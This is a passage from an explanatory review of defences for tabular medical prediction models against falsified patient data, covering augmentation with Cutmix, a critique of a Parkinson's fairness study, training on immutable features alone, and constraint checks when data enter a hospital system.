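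These gains could shrink under a stronger attack. The foundation models did best when they were trained and tested with the same attack, and a longer evolutionary search found more weaknesses in the undefended versions.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried data augmentation, which adds artificial records to the training data. They used six methods, five of which were generative models. The sixth, Cutmix, randomly mixes half the features of two real records with the same outcome. In 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, at least one form of augmentation made adversarial training more effective, and Cutmix was the best method in seven. On the intensive-care data, augmentation helped every network except TabNet. Some methods that improved ordinary accuracy reduced robustness.

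Cutmix's success on patient data is a little surprising, because mixing rows can combine one patient's weight with another's height and leave a body mass index that doesn't match the two. A clinical version could recompute derived features after mixing. None of these experiments trained the same model with and without a mask, so the benefit of masking in the invented example still needs to be tested on real patients.

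### The Parkinson's disease study

*Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) does not test the kind of training discussed here, although it appears to combine adversarial robustness with fairness. The researchers trained models to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using a research cohort of 1,084 participants. They removed age, sex and race from the inputs and used them only afterwards, to compare errors between groups. No attack could therefore alter those features.

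Neither of the attacks Muhammad and colleagues used searched for a harmful change to a particular patient's measurements. One flipped 5% of the diagnoses in the training data and left the test data clean. The other added a column that matched a sensitive attribute, such as race, for 90% of people. For a neural network, they also used "adversarial debiasing", which they list under adversarial robustness. It is a fairness method that typically trains a second network to guess the sensitive attribute from the first network's output, and trains the first to prevent this. It cut the gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions from 9.4 to 3.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9%. These results don't show whether it made the network more resistant to altered inputs.

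The reported damage from the attacks is uncertain. In the racial comparison, the decision tree's accuracy falls from 81.5% in one column of the table to 71.1% in the next. According to the text, the flipped diagnoses caused this fall, but according to the table's caption, the columns compare the model without and with a fairness correction. In a separate experiment with no attack, that correction alone lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 74.6%, so it could account for most of the fall. The tables for the decision tree also list a recall of about 70% beside a true positive rate of 0.05, although these are two names for the same quantity.

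Muhammad and colleagues claim adversarial robustness as an advantage of their models over earlier ones. Removing age stops an intruder from fooling a model by editing the age column. The experiments measure damage to the models and do not demonstrate any other defence against altered patient data.

### Using only immutable features

The simplest defence is to train the model on immutable features alone, a naive approach that Mathov and colleagues mention but do not test. It works perfectly against an actor who cannot alter those features.

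The naive defence, which discards all alterable features from the start, can still lose accuracy unnecessarily. In the two-input example, a model that uses only the genetic score is right 69.1% of the time, whatever the patient does to the laboratory value. The model trained with a mask is right 76.0% of the time even after the attack. The two models become the same only if the patient can move the laboratory value by 1 or more, which is enough to remove its whole signal. Adversarial training with a mask thus discards an alterable feature only when it has become useless.

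In medicine, the discarded features are mostly those that show disease. Two 70-year-old men with the same genotype and medical history may arrive in intensive care on the same day. If one recovers while the other's kidneys fail, a model that uses only fixed features still predicts the same risk for both throughout their stay. Its predictions cannot reflect the effects of treatment or alert anyone that a patient is getting worse.

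The defence is also unfair if the remaining inputs are mainly demographic. Suppose a disease affects 20% of men over 60 and 5% of women over 60, and a clinic flags anyone whose risk exceeds 10%. In this age group, a model that uses only age and sex flags every man and no women. It misses every case among the women, and four-fifths of the men it flags are healthy. Muhammad and colleagues removed age, sex and race for fairness, whereas the naive defence might leave a model with little besides these features.

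Limiting a model to fixed features also doesn't stop an intruder, who can edit the records of those features. With so few inputs, one false birth date could change the prediction, and the model would have no blood test results to offset the error.

### Checks when data enter the system

A hospital can also try to catch false data before they reach the model. *TabularBench* describes a monitoring system that checks each row against the domain constraints and quarantines any that breaks one. This check would catch a systolic pressure of 95 with a diastolic of 100, or a weight entered in pounds in a kilogram field. It would miss a glucose of 118 that a clerk enters as 112, because both values are ordinary.

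In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a proofreading program removed 87.4% of the successful adversarial examples that used misspellings but only 7.3% of those that used synonyms. On botnet traffic, all the FENCE examples satisfied the known constraints and none of the PGD examples did, so a check based on those constraints would stop only the PGD examples.

*TabularBench* describes a monitoring system in which a quarantined row counts as rejected. A bank can refuse a suspicious loan application, but a hospital still has to treat the patient, so somebody must confirm the values by hand. If a check wrongly stops 1% of genuine rows, a hospital with 10,000 rows a month has 100 false alarms to investigate, many of them for patients with rare but real results. Staff may start to dismiss the warnings without reading them.

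The hospital needs a second source, such as a repeat blood test or the pharmacy's own list of drugs, to catch a plausible false value. It could reserve these checks for patients whose prediction would flip if one alterable input changed slightly. For the woman with a glucose of 118, that would mean repeating the test before acting on the model's answer.

If the system's checks reliably block impossible rows, adversarial training can leave those rows out of $S(x)$ and focus on false values that would pass the checks. The model then loses less accuracy because it isn't trained to resist changes that could never reach it. But if the hospital later switches off a check because it produces too many warnings, the model will receive rows that were left out of its training.
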